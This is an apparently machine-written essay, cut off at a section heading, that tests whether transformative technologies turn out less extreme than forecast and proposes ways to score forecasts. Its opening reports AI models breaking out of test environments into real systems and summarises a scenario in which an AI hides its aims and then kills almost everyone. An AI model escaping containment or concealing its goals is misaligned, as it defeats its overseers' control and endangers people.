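# Do transformative technologies turn out less extreme than forecast? Testing the heuristic and its use for advanced AI

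## The claim that new technologies turn out less extreme than forecast

A common rule of thumb, here called the *middle heuristic*, holds that a powerful new technology will turn out less extreme than its enthusiasts hope and its alarmists fear. It applies to *transformative technologies*, meaning those that serious people at the time expected to change society on a large scale, for good or ill. Nuclear power, genetic engineering, the internet and nanotechnology all fit that description, as does artificial intelligence (AI) today.

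Someone can use this heuristic without knowing how a reactor or a language model works. They only need to know what the two camps expect and settle somewhere between them. Applying it to AI gives a forecast of large but manageable change, with neither human extinction nor an end to disease and poverty. Whether to trust it depends on how often it would have worked for past technologies.

### The heuristic in the AI debate of autumn 2026

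Jacob Coxon, who had done research on training AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two leading AI developers, resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026. In a post on X, he accused the companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger wrote, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* (City AM, 2026) reports that he considered the risk from current models low but worried about a superintelligence that emerges once AI systems improve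 themselves.

Readers were already nervous. That summer both companies had disclosed that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Within days Coxon's post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

The positions in the argument that followed were very far apart. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), who is sceptical about AI doom, quoted one ending of "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In that ending, an AI hides its aims during a period of cures and prosperity, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of the scenario, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at between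 one in five and one in three. Messer (2026), in *The death of humanity*, wrote in *Fortune* that no such death was coming and that "the most magical age in human history" was arriving.

Several commentators answered the alarm about AI by pointing to history. In *AI alarmism is all too human*, George Pitcher (2026), an Anglican priest and columnist, lists past scares that came to nothing. In the early years of the internet, people predicted that SATAN, a security tool for computer networks, would cause fraud and chaos in financial markets. People also expected the Millennium Bug, a fault in the way older software stored dates, to crash aircraft and trigger nuclear attacks at the end of 1999. Nuclear energy, once associated with film villains, now counts among the cleanest energy options. Pitcher expects fears about AI to prove similarly unfounded, but he applies this reasoning only to its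 predicted harms and more or less takes its benefits for granted.

*Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (Schlott, 2026), a November commentary on the site of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, also leans hopeful. Its headline continues, "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". Schlott expects a good outcome based on the past, which is different from expecting a moderate one.

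In *The Future Doesn’t Get Predicted — It Gets Produced*, the philosopher Carissa Véliz (2026) called the record of predictions about disruptive technology "abysmal" and urged readers to ask who is making a prediction, what data they are using, and what they stand to gain. A record that bad counts against reassuring forecasts as much as frightening ones. Véliz therefore declined to forecast and wrote instead about the future she would like people to build.

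*AI isn't going to be what you expect*, an October 2025 post on the economics blog Economist Writing Every Day, applies the claim to both hopeful and fearful expectations of AI. It argues that both are "almost guaranteed to be wrong" because people put themselves at the centre of their forecasts. Optimists imagine AI supplying the skill they lack, while pessimists imagine it making the skill they sell worthless. The post's own forecast is more moderate. It predicts that AI will show up in almost everyone's work, will disappoint in many ways, and will take at least five to seven years longer than people expect. The evidence is a personal memory of the dot-com boom and bust, which the post admits is a sample of one.

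### Amara's law, the fallacy of the middle, and "normal technology"

The middle heuristic is easily confused with Amara's law, the saying that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation. Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978 and also gives a similar maxim that the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider published in 1965. The saying's origin is uncertain. Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* includes a note from Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984 and supposes that it first appeared in some report from the 1960s or 1970s. Saffo adds that Amara regarded it as an observation more than a law.

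Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) gives an economic explanation for each half of the law. In the short run, purchasing rules, incompatible equipment, training needs and settled staff routines slow the adoption of a working invention. In the long run, many thousands of firms and users experiment in parallel and copy what works, producing a combined result that nobody could have known at the start. Digital music followed this pattern. MP3 compression solved the technical problem of moving songs across networks, but licences and payment systems did not yet exist, and the industry faced lawsuits and declining revenue. An observer at that point could reasonably have called the technology overhyped. Over the next two decades, streaming changed how people produce, distribute, discover and pay for music.

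Amara's law describes how a prevailing expectation errs over time, while the middle heuristic compares an outcome with two rival expectations at a given date. The two can conflict. Suppose enthusiasts forecast that 60 percent of households will own a device after ten years and 80 percent after thirty, while doubters forecast 5 and 10 percent. If the real figures are 20 and 95 percent, the enthusiasts' forecast was too high at year ten and too low at year thirty, which is consistent with Amara's law. But the middle heuristic holds only at year ten, because the year-thirty figure is above both forecasts. Anyone who accepts the second half of Amara's law therefore has a reason to doubt the middle heuristic over long horizons.

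The claim is also related to the fallacy of the middle, the mistake of supposing that the truth lies between two opinions merely because people hold both. Palomar College's *False Compromise*, a teaching page on bad arguments, calls one form of it "splitting the difference" and cites as its probable source an 1816 essay by William Hazlitt, who wrote of a type of critic for whom truth lies "between the extremes of right and wrong". The page gives an example from August 2019, when the National Hurricane Center expected Hurricane Dorian to come ashore anywhere from Miami to Charleston. Someone on National Public Radio asked whether that meant it would probably hit Jacksonville, roughly halfway. It didn't, because the range reflected uncertainty about where the storm would land and put Jacksonville in no extra danger.

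The middle heuristic avoids this fallacy only if past outcomes support it, not just the existence of two opposing opinions. Betting on Jacksonville would have been sensible if past storms had usually landed near the centre of the forecast range. Similarly, the heuristic would have support if past technologies had usually turned out between the two camps' forecasts. As in the hurricane example, the midpoint also shifts whenever someone with a more extreme view joins one side, and some disputes have no midpoint, such as whether humanity will survive the coming decades.

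Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, introduced the phrase "AI as normal technology" in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. Their thesis is about how a technology comes to affect society, which they say happens through deployment. The phrase can also suggest a moderate forecast, but they count even electricity and the internet as normal, and their thesis does not place the effects of AI halfway between two forecasts. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) later insisted that normal means neither mundane nor predictable. Some harms, such as the "AI psychosis" they link to chatbots that flatter their users, surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people had predicted did not materialise. They also explain in the guide why a "middle ground" between their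 view and that of "AI 2027" is hard to find.

### The outside view and the inside view

If a track record separates the heuristic from the fallacy, it matters how one reasons from that record. The standard illustration comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who assembled a team in Israel in the 1970s to write a school textbook on judgment and decision making. *Beware the 'inside view'* recalls that after about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and everyone felt they had made good progress. They guessed that they needed two more years. Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, then thought back over similar teams he had known. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* reports his answer that 40 percent of them had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Fox also rated Kahneman's team a little below average. The project took eight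 years, and nobody ever used the textbook.

The guess of two years came from the *inside view*, or forecasting from the details of the case itself, such as the chapters already written, the pace so far and the people in the room. Fox's figures supplied the *outside view*, or forecasting from the record of similar cases. Collins points out in *The outside view* that such an estimate contains none of the details of the particular book. The similar teams made up the *reference class*, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable to the current one. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in the reference class, and here the base rate of never finishing was 40 percent. Planners have since developed the outside view into a formal method called reference class forecasting. The American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005, and *From Nobel Prize to project management*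 describes its use on a tram line in Edinburgh.

A forecast based on past cases depends heavily on the choice of reference class, so two people can both count correctly and still disagree. Conceptually's *reference class forecasting* describes what it calls reference class tennis, in which one player says that books usually take a year to write and the other replies that this book is a cookbook, and cookbooks take more than five.

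The middle heuristic is an outside view that uses past transformative technologies as its reference class. Applying it requires a base rate, which is the share of those technologies that turned out between the two camps' forecasts. Fox could give a number for his base rate, but Pitcher offers only a handful of scares and the blogging economist only one boom.

### Why the heuristic appeals, and why it needs a test

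The claim is appealing because extreme forecasts spread easily. Coxon's post did, and Véliz received dozens of press requests in a couple of days. Media attention can also increase fear regardless of the danger. Marie Boran's column *Don't panic! It's always been like this!* (2026) cites a 1999 paper by George Gaskell of the London School of Economics, who found that the volume of coverage, not the underlying risk, predicted public fear.

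Many extreme forecasts have also failed. Boran recalls newspapers of the 1940s warning that electronic computers might become "the monster in control". The political scientist John Mueller (2026) collects a century of mistaken predictions of doom in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*. They include the claim after the First World War that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and Hans Morgenthau's statement in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war. Ball (2026) makes a similar charge about AI forecasts in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, whose summary states that most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong.

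But a few remembered failures don't show how often such forecasts fail. People remember them because they failed, and nobody in the debate has counted the warnings that came true. The lists also consist mostly of pessimists' errors, and even a complete list of those could not show that outcomes fall in the middle, because it would not show whether the optimists of the day were right. Marc Andreessen, for example, in an essay for his venture-capital firm, a16z, cites Pessimists Archive, the same collection of old technology panics that Pitcher uses, to support a thoroughly optimistic view of AI.

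Bregman (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from forecasts about AI alone. *Yes, you should panic about AI* says that the experts who sounded reasonable have been wrong for over a decade, while those who said "completely insane things" have been right. His list is as selective as Pitcher's until someone scores both sides by the same rules.

A feared event may also fail to happen because people acted to prevent it. Pitcher, who worked on the Millennium Bug in the British Cabinet Office, says the disasters did not happen "because we were on top of it". If so, the warning may have been right about what would have happened had nobody acted, and the episode is as much a reason to act as a reason to stay calm. Counting it as a false alarm leaves out the possible effect of prevention.

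Forecasts stated as probabilities raise a different problem, because a single outcome can discredit a forecast that names a quantity and a date but is only weak evidence against one that gives a modest probability. Mueller observes that if humanity is still here in ten years, those who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction can claim to have been 90 percent right. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent gives survival a probability of 0.90, and someone who puts it at 1 percent gives it 0.99, so ten uneventful years would shift the odds between the two by a factor of only 1.1.

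A fair test therefore has to start by turning the saying into claims that an outcome could prove wrong. There are three, and a technology can satisfy one while failing another. The next step is to set rules for whose forecasts count and to review what earlier attempts to score technology forecasts found. One can then score the claims on nuclear power, on recombinant DNA (the joining of genetic material from different organisms) and genetic engineering, on the internet and on nanotechnology. Those cases could make the heuristic look better than it is, so the test also needs a search for technologies that went beyond what either camp forecast. The record then needs a correction, because a catastrophe large enough to end civilisation would have left nobody to record it. The test can then turn to AI, first by checking the forecasts about it that have already come due, and then by asking whether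 it belongs in the same reference class as the earlier technologies. Even Boran, who expects the present panic to look silly in thirty years, concedes that alarms from a technology's own builders are "a genuinely new development". The last step is to decide how strong a conclusion the record can support.

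## Turning the saying into claims that can be scored

Scoring the middle heuristic on a past technology requires an *outcome measure*, a quantity that people forecast at the time and that somebody later measured, such as installed capacity, deaths, cost or the share of people who use the technology. The *optimist and pessimist forecasts* are the most and least favourable figures that serious, identifiable people gave for it at a stated date. The optimists' figure is the higher one for capacity but the lower one for deaths or cost, so the arithmetic is easier to follow with a "low" and a "high" forecast, whichever camp made them.

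### Three claims in one saying

The *bracketing claim* is that the outcome lies between the low forecast and the high one. An outcome above the high forecast is an *overshoot*, and one below the low forecast is an *undershoot*. Either refutes the claim for that technology.

The *midpoint claim* is that a forecast halfway between the two camps' forecasts has a smaller error than either. Anyone who plans around the middle figure relies on this claim, which is harder to satisfy than bracketing. Suppose doubters expect 10 percent of households to own a device after twenty years, enthusiasts expect 90 percent, and the real figure is 85 percent. The outcome lies between the forecasts, but the midpoint of 50 percent is off by 35 points, while the enthusiasts' forecast is off by 5.

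The *no-extremes claim* is that the outcome is neither a civilisation-scale catastrophe nor a civilisation-scale transformation. Because it doesn't refer to a forecast, scoring it requires thresholds. A workable threshold for catastrophe is the death of a tenth of the world's population within ten years, and one for transformation is a lasting doubling of the growth rate of world output per person. Both figures are arbitrary, and the transformation threshold is high. Under a lower one, such as daily use by most people alive, the internet would count as a transformation.

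A technology can satisfy the no-extremes claim and fail the other two. This would happen if forecasters expected a device to reach between 2 and 4 percent of households and it reached 9 percent. The reverse can also happen, because an outcome between two forecasts is still drastic if both forecasts are drastic. Suppose one camp expects a weapon to kill 100 million people, the other expects it to kill 6 billion, and it kills 3 billion. The outcome falls between the forecasts and close to their midpoint of 3.05 billion, but it is still extreme.

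### What averaging guarantees

The term bracketing comes from research on combining opinions. Larrick and Soll (2006), in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions*, used it for two estimates that fall on different sides of the truth, and pointed out that the average of the two must then be more accurate than the judges are on average. Suppose the forecasts are 40 and 60. If the truth is 50, each forecaster errs by 10 and the midpoint by 0. If the truth is 70, the forecasters err by 30 and 10, an average of 20, and the midpoint also errs by 20. Taking the midpoint therefore has a smaller expected error than picking one of the two forecasters at random when they bracket the truth, and the same expected error when they don't.

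Larrick and Soll's experiments showed that people commonly believe the average of two estimates will be no more accurate than the average judge. People made this mistake whether they reasoned from summary figures, particular estimates or the bare concept, though they made it less often as the rate of bracketing rose. To that extent, splitting the difference has more merit than people intuitively think.

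The guarantee is weaker than the midpoint claim because it compares the midpoint with the average forecaster, while the claim compares it with both forecasters. If the forecasts are 40 and 60 and the truth is 57, the forecasters err by 17 and 3, an average of 10. The midpoint errs by 7, which is better than the average but worse than the forecast of 60. Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, give the exact condition. When two estimates lie on opposite sides of the truth, their average beats the better one only if the other's error is less than three times as large. The midpoint therefore beats both forecasts only when the outcome lands in the middle half of the gap between them, which for forecasts of 40 and 60 is between 45 and 55.

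Over several technologies, the midpoint can have a lower average error than either camp without ever being the closest forecast, because the closest camp can change from one technology to the next. Suppose the camps forecast 40 and 60 for each of two technologies, and the outcomes are 42 and 58. The low forecast is closest the first time and the high forecast the second, but the midpoint's average error is 8, against 10 for each camp. Someone who couldn't tell beforehand which camp to trust would have done best with the midpoint. A fair test should report both how the midpoint did in each case and its average error over all of them.

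This advantage disappears if one camp is reliably better by a wide enough margin. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, analysed two people whose errors are independent and average zero. If the better person's error variance is *a* and the other's is *b*, the variance of their simple average is (*a* + *b*)/4. This is smaller than *a* only if *b* is less than three times *a*, which means the worse person's typical error is less than about 1.7 times the better person's.

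*When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (Ihsine and Ihsine, 2026) measures how much error ignoring that limit can add. For 145 software projects, a human estimate of the work involved was far more accurate than three statistical models. Giving all four equal weight raised the average error, on a logarithmic scale, from 0.239 to 0.455. In three other collections of projects, where no source stood out, equal weighting lowered the error by between 1.5 and 8.6 percent, but none of those reductions was statistically significant. If one camp in a debate about a technology understands it better than the others, averaging the camps' forecasts loses much of the benefit of that understanding.

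### What chance alone would produce

A finding that four out of five technologies landed between the two forecasts means little unless we know how often that would happen by chance. The simplest benchmark treats the truth and the two forecasts as exchangeable, like three draws from the same distribution. Three different numbers can be ordered in six equally likely ways, and the truth is in the middle in two of them, so chance alone would produce bracketing one third of the time.

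The same reasoning extends to any number of forecasts. *Assessing the reliability of ensemble forecasting systems under serial dependence* (Bröcker, 2018) shows for weather forecasts that an outcome drawn from the same distribution as the forecasts is equally likely to take any rank among them. With *n* forecasts there are *n* + 1 possible ranks, and only the top and bottom ones lie outside the forecasts' range. The outcome therefore falls inside the range (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) of the time, or 9/11 (82 percent) for ten forecasts.

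Meteorologists use these ranks to check whether a set of forecasts has the right spread. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, explains that the truth falls at or beyond the edges of the set too often when the forecasts are packed too closely together, and near the centre too often when they are spread too widely. The middle heuristic is in effect a guess that forecasts about new technologies are spread too widely.

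How much a tally shows depends heavily on the number of forecasts. The probability that five technologies in a row would land between two randomly chosen forecasts by luck is one third to the fifth power, or 1 in 243. If the scorer instead took the highest and lowest of ten forecasts each time, the probability would be 37 percent, and a perfect record would be unremarkable. Because the heuristic concerns the extremes of a debate, scorers will nearly always be using the highest and lowest of many forecasts. Both figures assume that the five cases are independent. Bröcker warns that ranks in a series of forecasts generally are not, and technologies that share a decade, a press and some of the same forecasters are unlikely to be independent either.

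Another benchmark assumes that each of two forecasts is equally likely to be too high or too low, independently of the other. The truth then falls between them half the time. This benchmark is higher than one third because it treats the truth as a fixed target. When the truth and the forecasts are exchangeable draws, the truth is sometimes extreme, and both forecasts then miss on the same side.

A shared bias lowers the bracketing rate. If each forecast is independently too high with probability *q*, the probability that one is high and the other low is 2*q*(1 − *q*), since this can happen in two ways. At *q* = 0.9 this is 18 percent. Herzog and Hertwig found a similar rate when they had 101 students in Basel guess the dates of 40 historical events. The guesses of two different students bracketed the true date in 17.6 percent of cases.

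Forecasters who draw on the same information also tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three AI models on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among people. If the quantity being forecast is continuous and errors are normally distributed around zero, two forecasts whose errors have correlation *r* bracket the truth arccos(*r*)/π of the time. That is 50 percent when *r* is 0, 40 to 47 percent over the range typical of people, and 22 percent when *r* is 0.77. A low count of bracketed outcomes may therefore mean only that both camps used the same mistaken figures.

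The benchmarks are lower for the midpoint claim, because the outcome has to land in the middle half of the gap. By chance, it would land there one time in six if the outcome and both forecasts were drawn from the same uniform distribution, and about 30 percent of the time if the forecasts were centred on the truth with independent, normally distributed errors of equal typical size. The no-extremes claim has no benchmark of this kind, so judging it requires knowing how often technologies of comparable promise have crossed the thresholds.

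### A score for where the outcome fell

A verdict of "inside" or "outside" leaves out how far inside or outside the outcome was. A position score keeps that information:

position score = (log outcome − log low) / (log high − log low)

The score is 0 if the outcome equals the low forecast and 1 if it equals the high one. A score below 0 means the outcome undershot the low forecast, and a score above 1 means it overshot the high one. The score is the same for any base of logarithm.

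In a hypothetical case, doubters expect 10 power plants of a new design to be running after thirty years, enthusiasts expect 1,000, and the actual number is 100. The base-10 logarithms are 1, 3 and 2, so the score is (2 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 0.5. The score would be −0.20 if only 4 plants were running and 1.24 if 3,000 were.

Logarithms suit the task because forecasts about new technologies can differ by a factor of ten or a hundred. On a log scale, a forecast ten times too high is as wrong as one ten times too low, which is how Ihsine and Ihsine treat their software estimates. On a linear scale, the enthusiasts' error of 900 plants would be ten times the doubters' error of 90, even though both were off by a factor of ten.

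The choice of scale can't change whether the forecasts bracket the outcome, since taking logarithms keeps numbers in the same order, but it can reverse the result for the midpoint. On the log scale, the point halfway between 10 and 1,000 is 100, so the midpoint forecast for the invented plant was exactly right. On the linear scale, the midpoint is 505, which misses by 405, far more than the doubters did. If 500 plants had been running instead, the linear midpoint would have been almost exactly right, while the log midpoint would have been off by a factor of 5, compared with a factor of 2 for the enthusiasts. Only outcomes from 258 to 316 plants satisfy the midpoint claim on both scales. A scorer who picks the scale after seeing the outcome can therefore often get whichever answer they prefer.

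Mixing the scales causes a subtler error. Suppose someone takes 100, the log midpoint of the two camps' forecasts of 10 and 1,000, and then measures its error in plants. If 900 plants are running, the camps miss by 890 and 100, an average of 495, but the log midpoint misses by 800. It does worse than the average forecaster even though the forecasts bracket the truth. Larrick and Soll's result shows that this cannot happen when the averaging and the scoring use the same scale. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) similarly notes that, for probabilities, the proof that averaging helps does not carry over to averages taken on a log-odds scale.

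A forecast of zero cannot be placed on the log scale, because zero has no logarithm. This will come up often, since "it will never work" and "nobody will be harmed" are both forecasts of zero. If zero is replaced with some tiny number, the score depends on which number is chosen. If the doubters' forecast for the invented plant is 1, an outcome of 100 scores 0.67. If their forecast is a thousandth of a plant, the same outcome scores 0.83, and at a millionth it scores 0.89. As the substitute shrinks, the score for any positive outcome approaches 1, the score it would get if the enthusiasts had been right. It is better to use the linear scale for such cases, or to replace zero with the smallest amount that would have shown the doubters to be wrong, such as one working plant, and to make that replacement before looking at the outcome.

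The score also depends on how far apart the camps' forecasts were. An outcome three times the high forecast scores 1.24 when the forecasts differ by a factor of 100, but 2.58 when they differ by a factor of 2. The ratio of the outcome to the nearer forecast is therefore worth recording next to the score.

### Choices that can settle the verdict in advance

A case's score may depend more on whose forecast counts as the extreme than on what happened later. If 3,000 plants are running and the highest forecast counted is the enthusiasts' 1,000, the case is an overshoot. If the scorer also counts one retired engineer who predicted 50,000, the same outcome falls well within the range of forecasts. Requiring forecasters to be serious and identifiable helps only if the scorer applies the requirement the same way whatever the result, and the forecasts people remember are a poor sample. The forecasts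 should also date from roughly the same time, because someone writing fifteen years later has seen how the first plants turned out.

Picking two forecasters because they disagree is enough to make their forecasts bracket the truth more often. Van de Calseyde and Efendić (2025), in *Disagreeing Perspectives Enhance Inner-Crowd Wisdom for Difficult (but Not Easy) Questions*, asked people to estimate percentages, such as China's share of world tea production, and then to answer again. Some simply made a second guess, while others answered as a friend whose opinions were very different from their own. In two experiments with nearly 1,200 people each, the two guesses bracketed the truth 21 and 18 percent of the time when people simply guessed again, and 36 and 42 percent of the time when they answered as the friend.

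The extra bracketing did not reliably make the averages more accurate. Compared with a simple second guess, the friend's answer helped on hard questions, where first guesses were far off, but hurt on easy ones, where it pulled good guesses away from the truth. The same could happen when forecasting a technology. The outcome is likely to fall between the forecasts of two fierce opponents, but if one of them was nearly right, the midpoint is a bad forecast.

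The scorer has almost as much freedom in choosing the outcome measure. The invented plant fit the bracketing claim when the measure was the number of plants. But if the enthusiasts expected its electricity to cost 3 cents a unit, the doubters expected 6, and it cost 11, then both camps were too optimistic and the claim fails on cost. A scorer who tries four independent measures, each with a one-third chance of bracketing, will find at least one success about 80 percent of the time. The safest choice is a measure that was central to the camps' disagreement and for which both gave figures, such as installed capacity for nuclear power.

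The date also has to be fixed, because a growing technology can pass through the whole range of forecasts. With forecasts of 10 and 1,000 plants, 4 plants running after fifteen years would be an undershoot, 100 after thirty a success, and 3,000 after sixty an overshoot. The forecasters named year thirty, so that is the year to score. Figures for other years are worth noting, but they don't test the predictions.

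Some pairs of forecasts are so far apart that no outcome could fall outside them. If one camp expects nobody to adopt a technology and the other expects everybody to, bracketing is certain. The same is true when one side predicts no deaths and the other predicts human extinction, which is close to how some people frame the argument about AI. A case can test the bracketing claim only if we can name a possible outcome below the low forecast and another above the high one.

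### The scoring sheet

The sheet below applies these rules to the invented power plant, assuming the scorer found ten serious forecasts. The scorer should fill in the rows down to the choice of scale before looking up the outcome.

| Entry | What to record | Invented power plant |
|---|---|---|
| Measure and date | One quantity, and the year the forecasters named | Plants running after thirty years |
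| Forecasts | Low and high figures, who made them and when, and how many serious forecasts the scorer found | 10 and 1,000, from ten forecasts |
| Room to fail | A possible outcome below the low forecast and one above the high forecast | 4 plants; 3,000 plants |
| Scale | Log, unless a forecast of zero rules it out; linear as a check | Log |
| Outcome | The measured figure | 100 |
| Bracketing claim | Holds, overshoot or undershoot, with the chance benchmark | Holds; benchmark 82 percent |
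| Position score | Log and linear, plus the ratio to the nearer forecast if the outcome is outside the range | 0.50 log, 0.09 linear |
| Midpoint claim | Whether the midpoint beat both camps on each scale | Holds on log, fails on linear |
| No-extremes claim | Whether the outcome crossed either threshold | Holds |

If one camp never gave a figure, the first two claims can't be scored for that technology, even if the result looks moderate in hindsight. The no-extremes claim can still be scored, because it depends only on what happened.

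## Choosing forecasts, and what earlier scoring exercises found

The quality of the scoring sheet's results depends on the forecasts that go into it. Someone who picks a familiar technology and then looks for an enthusiast and a sceptic to quote already knows how the technology turned out, and can easily end up with a pair of forecasts that suits the outcome.

### Drawing a fair sample

The safest procedure is to take a list of technologies from a source that predates the outcomes and score everything on it. *The Year 2000*, published in 1967 by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, lists 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. The list includes the pervasive use of computers in business, but also human hibernation lasting months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Anyone listing the great technologies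 of the 1960s from memory today would include computers and probably forget hibernation, which would make the forecasters of 1967 look more reliable than they were. However, a list from the time leaves out whatever nobody foresaw, so the biggest surprises need a separate search.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, chose the 17 documents used in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). They dated from between 1964 and 2000 and made forecasts at least ten years ahead. Analysts dropped one document that only cited other people's forecasts, extracted 769 forecasts from the rest, and then looked up what had happened. They were able to verify 435. Only eight forecasts were too vague or otherwise unsuitable to assess, and most of the others went unverified because the analysts lacked time or reliable information about the outcome. Forecasts about things that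 governments measure were probably more likely to be verified, so even a carefully chosen sample can end up unrepresentative.

Forecasts should also come from documents of the time rather than later anthologies of failed predictions. *Overconfident Pessimism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, opens with examples typical of these anthologies. The physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that nobody would fly for fifty years, and they flew two years later. One reader asked how the post could call people overconfident without counting the pessimistic predictions that came true. The post's author conceded the point and withdrew a claim that present-day scientists are overconfident. Another reader complained that the anthologies cite their sources poorly, and that some entries may have been remarks about the state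 of a technology at the time rather than forecasts.

The way forecasts are chosen can drastically change a count of how many were right. Suppose sceptics dismissed 100 inventions and were right about 90 of them. An anthology of only the other ten dismissals would show sceptics being wrong every time.

The distortion is even worse for the bracketing claim. Anthologists choose dismissals because the technology outdid them and extravagant promises because it fell short. Anyone who takes the low forecast from a list of failed dismissals and the high forecast from a list of failed promises will therefore always find the outcome between them, even if most technologies landed outside the range. Much of the middle heuristic's intuitive appeal may come from remembering forecasts in this way.

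The scorer should copy each forecast's exact wording onto the sheet, because the wording affects whether the forecast can be checked. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) contrasts an easily checked 1980 forecast, that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, with a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The second is hard to check because the answer depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users. The scorer should also record any stated confidence. Someone whose predictions come true half the time was well calibrated if they gave each one a 50 percent chance, but overconfident if they gave each one 90 percent.

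Nuclear power, recombinant DNA, genetic engineering, the internet and nanotechnology are not a sample of this kind. They are worth scoring because people usually cite them in arguments about technological hopes and fears, and the scores show whether that evidence supports the heuristic. But people may cite them partly because they turned out undramatically. Even if all five fitted the heuristic, they would not give a base rate for transformative technologies in general.

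### How often technology forecasts come true

Most arguments about long-range forecasting rest on a handful of hits or failures, as Muehlhauser complains. A few researchers have scored larger collections of forecasts. The success rates they found range from 14 to 89 percent, and much of that spread probably comes from differences in what they counted as success.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) used a demanding test in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. A forecast succeeded only if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast's horizon on either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 for the year 2000, that meant between 1997 and 2003. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 38 to 39 percent of these forecasts succeeded when they looked up to ten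 years ahead, against 14 percent of those with longer horizons. The longer forecasts did worse even though the allowance grows with the horizon, from a year and a half either way for a five-year forecast to four and a half years for a fifteen-year one.

Fye and colleagues found that forecasters overestimated the wait for an event as often as they underestimated it. Mullins found the same balance in long-term forecasts about technology, the economy, population and several other subjects. If technologies generally disappoint their enthusiasts, one might expect events to arrive late more often than early. However, these comparisons include only predictions that eventually came true, because an event that never happens has no date to compare with the forecast. They therefore leave out the most serious cases of overpromising.

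*What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) scored Kahn and Wiener's list of 100 forecasts. Eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 percent of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which counted as accurate. In computing and communication about 80 percent were accurate, compared with less than about half in every other field. Albright attributes this to trends already visible in 1967, when computing and communication equipment had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper.

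Kahn and Wiener seem to have expected a much better score. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates on the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, checks that reading against the book's second list, of 25 less likely innovations. Kahn and Wiener gave those even odds, give or take a factor of five, or probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. Everything on the main list should then have had a chance above 83 percent. On this reading they were far too confident, although they also wrote that the book did not attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future.

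For most fields, then, reality fell short of what two prominent enthusiasts expected, which fits half of the middle heuristic. The other half is untested because nobody scored a matching list by pessimists. The computing forecasts also show the drawback of discounting every forecast. Someone in 1967 who moved every forecast on the list halfway towards a sceptic's view would probably have been more accurate about hibernation but less accurate about computers, which mattered far more.

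Kott and Perconti studied forecasts from the 1990s about the military technology of 2020. They drew 81 statements from five sources, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists made 637 assessments of the statements, from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average accuracy was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information did better. Those on sensing, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those on weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. On looser measures, about 81 percent of the statements were at least half true, and 89 percent pointed to a line of research that still looked promising.

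The two tests differ too much for the gap between 76 percent and 14 percent to show that military forecasters are far better than others. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if, by 2020, anyone in the world had built and qualified a working system, put one on sale, or used one even experimentally. It could have arrived in any earlier year, and no army had to adopt it. Under the rule that Fye and colleagues used, a technology that arrived ten years early would have counted as a failure.

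Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, changing "possible" to "will", which made the test harsher. They also published two years before the forecasts fell due. They did not count technologies that appeared without being predicted, an omission they call a "far more profound limitation" than the difficulty of grading. Forecasts could therefore score well even if there were large surprises from technologies the forecasters never mentioned.

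### Generous and strict graders

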